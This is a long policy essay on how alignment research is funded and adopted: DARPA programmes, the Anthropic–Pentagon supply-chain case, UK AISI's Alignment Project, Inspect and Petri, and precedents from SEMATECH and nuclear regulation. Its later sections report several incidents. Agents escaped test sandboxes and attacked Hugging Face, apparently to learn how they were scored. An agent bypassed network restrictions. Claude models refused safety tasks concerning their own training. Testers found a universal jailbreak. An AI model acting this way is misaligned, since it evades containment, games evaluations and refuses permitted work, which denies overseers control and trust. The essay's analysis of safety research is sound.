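AICRAFT is a much smaller DARPA project that recruited directly from the alignment research community in early 2026. AE Studio, the software company that runs it, believed researchers had more ideas than time to test them. It offered to give six researchers a team of engineers each for two weeks. Each researcher would receive $1,000 and spend about two hours a week directing the team, which would do at least 60 hours of work. DARPA might then extend the most promising pilot by three months.

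Applications closed on 27 March, and AE Studio promised decisions in April. It does not appear to have published any results. Two weeks is enough to rule out some ideas, but it would be hard to learn much in that time about how well a method works on more powerful models.

One potential applicant asked what DARPA wanted to learn, since making today's language models more reliable is a different goal from aligning systems that write code better than any human. AE Studio answered that it was judging the proposals itself and wanted many kinds of ideas, especially ones nobody else would test. That gave researchers unusual freedom at the pilot stage, but they did not know what DARPA would look for when deciding whether to expand the project.

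The announcement started a public argument over whether alignment researchers should take the money. The case for taking it went roughly like this:

1. Armed forces will build and use AI whether or not alignment researchers help them.
2. They can't use a system that hides its objectives or behaves unpredictably in new conditions.
3. They therefore have both a reason to fund alignment research and the money to do it on a large scale.
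4. If alignment researchers refuse to take part, the military will still use AI, but it will be less safe.

A critic who opposed war on principle argued the opposite:

1. Armed forces are among the most dangerous users of AI, and want some systems that are dangerous by design.
2. Aligning AI to an armed force means making it do what that force wants.
3. Better alignment would therefore let the force use more dangerous systems.
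4. A safe system would also need firm moral principles, such as commitments to peace and lawful behaviour.

There is good evidence that the military will pay for research on reliability. Besides AI Forge, DARPA started the CLARA programme in February 2026 because it thought current AI systems offered weak assurance. CLARA will combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which can produce proofs (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). The Pentagon is also giving a group of universities $7.5 million over five years to work on a similar combination (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). But funding research doesn't guarantee that the military will use the results. The services were slow to adopt the software HACMS produced, even though professional attackers could not break into it.

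The main weakness in the case for taking part is that its second step undermines its conclusion. If unreliability stops armed forces from using AI, successful alignment research will lead them to use more of it. CoVar hopes for this, and says its work will lead to "more rapid adoption of AI for mission critical systems". If armed forces would use unreliable AI anyway, alignment research makes those systems safer without speeding up their use much. Both are probably true for different uses. An army might accept an unreliable assistant for paperwork but wait for strong evidence before letting AI choose targets, so research on reliability would most speed up the uses that worry the critic most.

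But the critic's argument doesn't account for accidents. An AI system that misread radar data during a nuclear crisis could kill millions of people on both sides, so even someone who opposes war has good reason to want that system to be reliable. The argument would be stronger if it were limited to research that mainly helps to deliver force.

Supporters also pointed out that the Pentagon funds AICRAFT as basic research (category 6.1), and compared it to an NSF grant. This helps their case if the results are public, because anyone can then use them. But DARPA can later use money from its other budget categories to turn a successful pilot into a more military project.

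Another reply was that a call for moral principles is a wish rather than a technical proposal, because writing "be good" into a training objective would not make a model good. Nobody knows how to guarantee a model's values, but developers already train models to refuse certain tasks, and that training can work well enough to worry the Pentagon.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It let the military use its Claude models for most purposes but ruled out two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

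In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, says that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and gave him three days to accept a similar term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in its work.

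Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

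Lin gave her final decision on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record of its reasons "slim". The law in her case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that it didn't apply to a company enforcing its contract in good faith. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out.

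The appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to do certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the law required bad intentions, but the court decided that a supplier's reasons for changing a product did not matter.

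Claude had refused some tasks from government users, although Anthropic later fixed those problems. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory offer updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products.

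The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

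### Whose limits should a military system follow?

Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who oversees DARPA, welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". Many people with no sympathy for autonomous weapons might agree with him, because voters can remove a government and courts and legislatures can restrain it, but nobody elects the staff of an AI company. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, makes a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He says that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders unsure what their tools will do.

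Seventeen former national security officials disagreed in a brief to the appeals court, described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted. They also thought the government had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. Their warning applies to research too, because a developer that hopes to sell to the military now has a reason not to adopt training methods that make a model's limits hard to remove, even if an alignment agency has proved that the methods work.

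Better research could settle part of the dispute. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If researchers could show that a model refuses orders only in a short, published list of situations, commanders could plan around those refusals, as they plan around the range of a missile. AI Forge's work on interpretability and on tracking changes between versions of a model could help provide this evidence.

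That would answer Thayer's complaint about uncertainty but not Michael's objection to the limits themselves. Even a perfectly predictable refusal to run an autonomous weapon would put a private company's opinion in the chain of command. Here the interests of the customer and the public may diverge. Making AI follow its operator reduces the danger that it pursues goals nobody chose, but doesn't protect against an operator who chooses terrible goals. It may even make that danger worse, because obedient AI could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

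A defence customer would therefore probably neglect research on limits that an operator can't switch off, or on monitors that report to someone outside the chain of command. It might be more open to research on whether a model can recognise an unlawful order, since the Pentagon's own contract term allows only lawful uses. An alignment agency could present this research as help with following the law, without asking commanders to accept a company's ethics.

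### Does a security label push alignment research out?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how criminals use AI.

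But AISI continued to work on AI systems that might escape human control. The research agenda it published a few months later included both alignment and control, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The change of name seems to have affected the institute's work on social harms more than its work on alignment, perhaps because loss of control is easier to describe as a security threat than unfair treatment by an algorithm. AISI also belongs to a civilian science department, so changing its name did not give it a military customer.

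The American equivalent has moved further. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025 (NIST, 2025), and it has since become CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It will look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in the systems of America's adversaries, but NIST does not list the same task for American systems. Its mandate also includes resisting foreign regulation that burdens American technology. CAISSI's staff have still studied how AI agents cheat on evaluations, which is an alignment problem. But a focus on demonstrable risks makes it harder to justify work on failures that only more powerful systems would produce.

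### How secrecy limits who benefits

AI Forge is fairly open for a defence programme. Its projects count as fundamental research, which the US government has tried to keep free of restrictions since 1985. GovSignals says researchers should release their results under permissive open-source licences. A developer in London or a regulator in Brussels could then use them without the Pentagon's permission.

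Foreign researchers would find it harder to take part. Only American universities can apply, and project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. Other foreign researchers can join a team but need approval before the team presents its proposal. Much of the world's alignment talent is outside the United States or working there on temporary visas, so the programme probably misses some good ideas because of these rules. The department is also becoming more cautious. In January, Michael ordered stronger protection against foreign exploitation for the research it funds, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*.

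Secrecy is more likely to become a problem as research gets closer to use. When a project no longer counts as fundamental research, standard Pentagon contracts bar the contractor from releasing even unclassified information without permission. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request to universities, DARPA asks whether they can handle classified work or "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. It also asks whether publication restrictions tend to delay their contracts. These questions don't commit DARPA to either kind of work, but they suggest it is at least considering what might follow the open projects.

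The most useful results might be the first that defence and intelligence agencies keep secret. Suppose a university publishes a tool that detects deception in AI agents, and an intelligence agency tests it on classified data and finds that it misses a third of cases. If the agency keeps those results secret, hospitals and banks might go on trusting the tool because nobody who knows about the failures is allowed to tell them.

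Intelligence agencies may also want to keep a flaw secret so they can use it. The US National Security Agency reportedly knew about a weakness in Windows for years before it told Microsoft. The agency's tool for exploiting the weakness then leaked, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which used the tool, disrupted hospitals across England. A reliable way to make AI models ignore their safeguards would be just as tempting to keep secret, since it might work on a rival's models as well as on those the public uses.

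Even a purely defensive discovery can stay hidden for decades. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method that didn't require the two sides to share a secret key beforehand. GCHQ did not reveal this until 1997. By then the method was protecting credit card payments on the internet, but only because three researchers at MIT had discovered it independently and published it in the 1970s. If a defence agency kept an alignment method to itself, developers would also have to wait for someone else to find it, and they might release several generations of more powerful AI in the meantime.

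## Which results would AI developers adopt?

New training methods depend on frontier AI developers to adopt them. Government testers can warn people about a model, and a hospital can refuse to buy it, but neither can change what the model learned. Outsiders can retrain a model if its developer has released the weights, which helps research but doesn't affect closed models or the models that developers train next. There are only a few frontier developers, and they are rarely required to adopt new methods.

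### What a developer weighs

Whether a developer adopts a result probably depends on how much computing it needs, how it affects the model's performance, and whether customers would notice the benefit. It also depends on how well the result fits systems the developer keeps secret, how it affects the company's legal position, and whether something has recently gone wrong.

Secrecy makes handing research to AI developers harder than it would be in most industries. A method that works on a small open model may fail in a developer's training process, which the method's inventors have never seen. The developer can't easily explain the failure without revealing how it trains its models, so outside researchers may never learn what to fix.

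Legal risk can make developers more or less willing to use outside tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Florida sent OpenAI criminal subpoenas after a gunman used ChatGPT to plan a mass shooting. A company in that position would want to show that it took every reasonable precaution, and an outside test could help it do so. But the test would also leave a record of faults the company knew about, which its lawyers may not want. Lawsuits can still bring quick changes. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls the next month.

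The table applies these considerations to three kinds of result. The entries are judgements about incentives.

| | Training method that improves the product | Independent test that could delay a release | Costly safeguard with no commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Acceptable if the model gets better | Small | High, and often recurring |
| Performance | Better | Unchanged, unless the developer has to fix a fault | Often slightly worse |
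| Product value | Customers notice | Reassures cautious buyers, but a delay loses sales | Customers see none |
| Secrecy | The developer can try it privately | Outsiders need an unreleased model | Rarely an obstacle |
| Liability | Little effect | Shows care, but records known faults | Helps if a court would expect it |
| After an incident | Little change | More pressure to accept it | The best chance of adoption |

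**The training method** needs little help from a government. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described using reinforcement learning from human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions. This training used less than 2 per cent of the computing that went into the original model. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without the training. The training made the models worse at some standard language tests, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax", but the team recovered most of it by mixing in some of the original training.

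AI developers may also adopt outsiders' research. Developers who trained models on people's preferences used to build a second model to predict which answers people would like, then adjust the main model to score well with it. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, which skips the second model and directly adjusts the main one to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta used it for Llama 3 a year later, and reported that it needed less computing than the main alternative and gave better results. Nobody had to persuade Meta, because the method was public and saved money. But the method makes a model follow whatever preferences are in the data, so its success doesn't show that developers would adopt a method whose only advantage was safety.

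**The independent test** is a more doubtful case. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets round a model's safeguards for a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had organised confirmed this. But as Transformer points out, AISI could not properly verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The new safeguards may well have worked, but OpenAI used AISI's finding without giving AISI a say in the release. Developers will probably welcome tests that find faults, but unless a law requires audits, they have little reason to let an outsider decide when they can sell a model.

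**Costly safeguards** have the weakest commercial case, yet developers have adopted some. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a study Anthropic published in 2025, describes separate AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The filters added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic still put filters of this kind on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its safety policy called for stronger protection, and a mass-casualty attack planned with Claude would have been ruinous for the company.

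Research on less immediate dangers can lose out to products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to align AI much smarter than people. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. An outside agency offering a safeguard against the same distant danger would have had even less chance of getting computing time.

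Developers also differ a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the best overall grade and puts OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so the companies might dispute its standards. But if the grades are roughly right, the developers most willing to adopt alignment research are the ones that already do the most safety work, and an agency that designs its research around them may produce little that the others would use.

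### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

AISI's Alignment Project is an example of public alignment research backed partly by developers. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, a substantial sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder, had paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work the year before.

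By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, ARIA, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities and venture capital investors. AISI's announcement doesn't list their individual contributions, so it is hard to tell what share of the money comes from companies that might use the results.

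AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries and funded 60, most likely with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

Research sponsors, who are UK AISI staff, judge the first round of applications, then spend a few weeks helping the shortlisted teams improve their plans. A separate panel assesses the full proposals, so that sponsors don't mark projects they helped to write. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. A company that pays for part of the programme could use its criteria to favour work it wants.

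OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that OpenAI's money does not influence the selection process and only lets AISI fund more projects that have already passed review. The timing supports this, since AISI had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. Anthropic and AWS were partners from the start, so they had more opportunity to influence the first round, though AISI does not appear to have said whether either scored any applications.

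Users' needs could also influence research through the application form. Applicants have to show that their research is "actionable", and UK AISI tells them to consider how it fits the needs of industry or regulators. A mathematician might therefore propose something closer to current models than she would otherwise have chosen. However, AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the selection board has no preference for quick results over long-term ones, or for experiments over theory.

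Some of the programme's advisers also have ties to AI developers or grant recipients. The seven listed by UK AISI include a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee; and Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. The advisers guide the programme's direction, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest when it reviews applications, so these connections don't prove favouritism. But an alignment agency will have trouble finding good advisers with no stake in who gets its grants.

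### Who owns the results, and who would want them?

Researchers keep the intellectual property they create, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that right on to others. This is sensible for alignment because a university could not sell one developer exclusive use of a safer training method.

The rules on publication are less clear. AISI told applicants that it would settle any restrictions case by case, depending on the funder. Its own grant agreement is not negotiable, but its *How to apply* warns that other funders may set different terms. Start-ups may receive venture capital, and their investors may want to keep commercially valuable results private. A developer could in theory pay for a project and limit what its researchers publish, although nothing suggests that any has.

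AISI describes three of the funded projects in detail, and developers would have very different reasons to adopt them:

- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new *optimiser*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Its behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict and steer what a model becomes. It might also make training faster, and a developer would want that even if it had no interest in safety.
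- LawZero is building "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker's training is meant to give it as little tendency as possible to pursue goals of its own. Companies that sell AI agents want systems that act independently, so they might use Scientist AI to check their agents but would be unlikely to replace them with it.
- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are using economic theory to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One question is what a system should remember and what it should forget. Someone would have to turn their answers into a design before a developer could try them.

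If AISI had asked developers to choose, they would probably have been most willing to support the optimiser. All three received money, which is some evidence that the companies have not taken control of the research agenda.

Continuity of funding may be a bigger problem than influence. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, which is a short time to develop a new theory. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round that summer. The programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A team that finishes a promising first project may therefore have no obvious way to pay for the larger test that would convince a developer.

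### How Inspect reached a frontier developer

AISI has had more success with Inspect, its free software for testing AI models. It built Inspect to run its own evaluations and released it in May 2024. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect and over 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection, Inspect Evals.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* acknowledges that the organisation would lose control over how the software worked, wait longer for new features, and perhaps spend weeks moving its existing tests. Apollo switched because Inspect would save months of work and make it easier to share tests with partners. It also trusted Inspect's maintainers, who often answered difficult questions within hours and added many requested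 features by the next morning. A research grant that ended once the software worked would not have funded this continuing support.

Other governments use Inspect, and METR has built its testing platform on it too. AISI's list of users does not name a frontier AI developer, but Anthropic uses Inspect indirectly. It based Petri, its own tool for alignment tests, on Inspect, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. In Petri, one AI model puts the model under test through a series of invented situations, and another scores how it behaved. Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. That counts as transition, even though Anthropic was not a designated customer and did not have to tell AISI what to build.

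AISI, in turn, used an early version of Anthropic's Petri in its own tests of Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic. AISI later added software that makes the test situations look more like real work inside an AI company. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. Anthropic thought other companies would be more likely to trust the results if no developer owned the tool.

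This is limited evidence of which results developers would adopt, because test software does not change the product and is therefore far easier to adopt than a training method. Petri also provides information while leaving all decisions to Anthropic, so Anthropic's use of it does not show that the company would accept a test that could block a release.

Wide use has not guaranteed funding. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals* appealed for $50,000 to keep the Inspect Evals collection going, even though the collection's users included AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's CAISI. Each user benefited whether or not it paid, so the collection had no reliable customer.

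### What can outsiders add?

Developers have their own alignment teams, with access to unreleased models and far more computing power than any university. If those teams would make the same discoveries a few months later, funding the agency's research achieves little.

OpenAI says companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no advantage in many other kinds. It wants outsiders to pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans, and that would still matter if today's methods stopped working on more powerful systems. The argument is sound, though giving AISI money could also be good publicity for OpenAI. Company researchers have good reason to study the kind of model their employer sells, so people with no product to ship may be more likely to look for flaws in the whole approach.

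Outsiders can also check claims that a company has an interest in believing. OpenAI can measure how well its safeguards work, but customers have good reason to trust a test more when the tester doesn't profit from the release. Public results are available to every developer, including those with small safety teams.

AI systems that do research could weaken the case for public funding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company with thousands of copies might test more alignment ideas in a week than a university could in a year. But there is evidence that judgement still limits what these systems can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two unpublished papers. The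 agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

An AI system might also do alignment research dishonestly, since the work could help restrict its successors. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI tested for this by simulating an AI company in which three Claude models worked as research assistants and had chances to sabotage safety research. None did, but two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused certain safety tasks, sometimes because the work concerned their own training.

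The result is encouraging but limited. AISI made its simulation realistic enough that the models could not reliably tell whether they were doing real work or the same work inside the simulation. But when asked, they could still identify the alignment tests, because the tasks looked suspicious. A more capable model might also sabotage research only when it was confident of getting away with it. Developers who want to automate alignment research need better tests of this kind, and they have a conflict of interest when they judge whether to trust their own AI with that research. A public agency may therefore contribute most by doing this testing, even if companies come to do nearly all the other research.

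### What changed in the summer of 2026

Developers now have reason to see containment (keeping AI agents inside the computers they are supposed to use) as protection for themselves as well as for other people. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests with faulty settings.

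The developers stopped some of their own work as a result. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned run. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent bypassed network restrictions during training. It paused training and other work that involved tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

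These pauses made safety research more commercially valuable. A secure sandbox used to be a cost with no obvious return, but a company that can't train its next model without one would pay a great deal for it. Monitoring that catches agents cooperating against instructions has gained value for the same reason. Developers have also asked for more outside scrutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having independent evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

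OpenAI also proposed in September that developers prepare safety cases before training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs already write them. A safety case for a model that doesn't exist yet is hard to write because nobody can test the model. The argument would have to rely on tests of earlier models, on the strength of the containment, or on a theory of what the training will produce.

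That could give alignment theory the users it has lacked. But if the developer also decides whether its own safety case is good enough, it could rely on containment and leave the theory out. The summer's incidents made containment urgent, and engineers can improve it within months. An agency that only followed developers' requests after July would probably have funded a lot of sandboxes and little research into why the agents focused so heavily on the scoring.

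These statements were also made under pressure. The tools developers still use a year after training resumes will show whether their needs have really changed.

### SEMATECH and the problem of trade secrets

In 1987, after losing much of the market to Japan, fourteen competing American chip companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium with a shared research agenda. It spent about $200 million a year, and the government paid half, through DARPA.

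SEMATECH's founders planned to develop better ways of making chips and share them among the members. But manufacturing methods were among the members' most valuable secrets, and they did not want to share their best work with competitors. Grindley, Mowery and Silverman (1994), in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, describe how the consortium moved towards helping the industry's equipment suppliers. Every member needed better machines, and helping a supplier revealed much less about a company's own factory. Some members disliked the change, and Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992.

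Even when customers controlled the agenda, they did not always use the results. SEMATECH put a lot of money into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. According to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), GCA's new machines were good, but SEMATECH's members had already committed to other suppliers and bought few of them. GCA's owner gave up on the business in 1993.

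Training methods are the closest thing AI developers have to those manufacturing secrets. If developers ran a shared alignment programme, it would probably move towards evaluation software, sandboxes and other tools that work with any model. Inspect and Petri fit this pattern, since developers can share both without revealing how they train their models. Work on how training shapes a model's goals would be the most likely to disappear, because testing it seriously would require developers to open up their training process.

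The comparison with SEMATECH is weaker in other ways. SEMATECH's members ran the consortium and lent it many of its staff, whereas the Alignment Project belongs to a public body and its researchers are mostly outsiders. Companies therefore have less power over AISI's programme. They are also less likely to use its results, because few of the researchers will bring what they learned back to a company, as SEMATECH's borrowed engineers did. AI developers have also been more open about safety than chip makers were about manufacturing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour, and both publish some of their alignment methods.

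SEMATECH may also have reduced private research. *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimated that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because they no longer had to duplicate each other's work. This saved the chip companies money, but a similar cut could be a loss for alignment if AI developers responded to public funding by shrinking their own teams when the field needed more work in total.

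### Depending on developers for access

AISI can test unreleased models because developers let it. AISI's director says in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that companies keep cooperating because its tests are rigorous. The institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have promised to work with it under wider agreements with the British government. A company that disliked AISI's findings could still answer emails more slowly or provide a model too late for a thorough test.

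This gives the institute a reason to be careful about what it publishes, but it has still published some results that are embarrassing for developers. It reported that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, while OpenAI was trying to convince people that the model was safe to release. The effect on the institute's choice of research questions is harder to see. The sabotage experiment covered only Anthropic's models, as part of a continuing collaboration with the company. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing it, but the results don't cover developers who would have refused.

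Open models can reduce this dependence. DeepSeek claimed that V4, whose weights anyone can download, was three to six months behind the leading closed models when it came out in 2026. Researchers can examine such a model's internal workings or retrain it without asking permission, but they can't use it to find out how a closed model's production safeguards work or what happens during the largest training runs.

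People who favour close cooperation reply that research will be used only if the agency works with developers, so some developer influence over the agenda is acceptable. They are largely right about training methods. An agency that kept its distance might also spend years on problems that company researchers had already solved in private. The argument is much weaker for tests and for research that finds faults. Apollo and METR did not need a developer's approval to adopt Inspect. A university team could use open models to show that a popular training method teaches AI to hide deception better, and could publish the result whether or not any developer wanted the research done. Developers would still have to decide whether to stop using the method.

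## Could regulators, auditors or infrastructure operators be the customer?

A customer whose job is to judge AI systems would want different research from one who builds or commands them. An official deciding whether a company may sell a model needs tests that the model can't cheat, evidence from the model's internals, and some idea of how much passing the tests proves. Research that makes the model better at writing code wouldn't help her. She could also use findings that developers would rather not hear.

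To be the customer, a regulator, auditor or infrastructure operator would need money to pay for research, expertise to judge it, and legal power to make developers respond to the results. In the 1970s, Britain's health department had the money but lacked the expertise to judge the research it paid for. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has the expertise but can't legally make developers respond. Nuclear energy is the best precedent, because the United States first let the agency promoting reactors run the safety research and later gave the regulator its own research office.

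### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to build a private nuclear industry and also protect the public from accidents. Its Division of Reactor Development worked on new kinds of reactor and also ran the safety research. The staff who judged licence applications worked in a separate office, and they could suggest experiments but had no money to order any.

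They worried most about a burst pipe. Water carries heat away from a reactor's fuel, and radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops. If the water escaped, an emergency system would have to flood the core again within a minute or so, or the fuel would start to melt. By 1967 the AEC's advisers accepted that molten fuel might break through the containment building around the reactor. Emergency cooling had therefore become the public's main protection, but nobody had tested it in a working reactor after a real loss of water.

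The AEC planned to do so in an Idaho test reactor called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests). According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work, the AEC hoped in 1963 to have LOFT ready by 1965. By early 1970 it expected to start the main experiments in late 1974. Meanwhile, companies were ordering much larger reactors than any in operation.

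Spending on safety research for ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Milton Shaw, who ran the division, was putting more into the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses and was the AEC's highest civilian priority. In fiscal 1970 breeder safety got $7 million, nearly a quarter of the safety research spending on both kinds of reactor.

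The AEC's promotional role was one of several causes. The Vietnam War had squeezed federal budgets, and Phillips Petroleum, the contractor for LOFT, managed the project badly. The AEC also redesigned LOFT in 1967, sensibly, to test emergency cooling instead of observing an uncontrolled meltdown. But Shaw chose which safety research to cut, and the AEC's commissioners supported him.

The licensing staff wanted the results but could do little to get them. They complained that Shaw's division didn't always tell them what projects would cost or when they would finish, and it ignored their requests for a study of reactors that could survive a meltdown. Reactor manufacturers didn't help because they thought their designs were already safe. An AEC adviser noted after one meeting that the manufacturers seemed to think the AEC should pay to answer any question it had raised.

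Budget officials asked why safety research needed more money when the Atomic Energy Commission was already licensing reactors it had judged safe. Any regulator could face the same question, since asking for research means admitting doubts about its past decisions.

### The emergency-cooling hearings

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four small tests with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with about twelve feet in a power reactor. When they let the water out through a break and turned on the emergency cooling, steam pressure kept the new water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it escaped through the break. The AEC relied on computer programs to predict how emergency cooling would work, and the programs had not predicted this. The tests didn't prove that a real reactor would fail, partly because the model had only one cooling loop and commercial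 reactors had two to four.

Harold Price, the head of licensing, wanted no public discussion until a task force had looked into the issue. The task force's chairman, Stephen Hanauer, soon learned that eight of the twelve researchers on LOFT's supporting tests were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. The *Washington Post* broke the story in May 1971. In June the commissioners adopted interim rules that limited the temperature of the fuel's metal casing in an accident to 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit. A few plants would have to run at slightly lower power, but licensing could go on.

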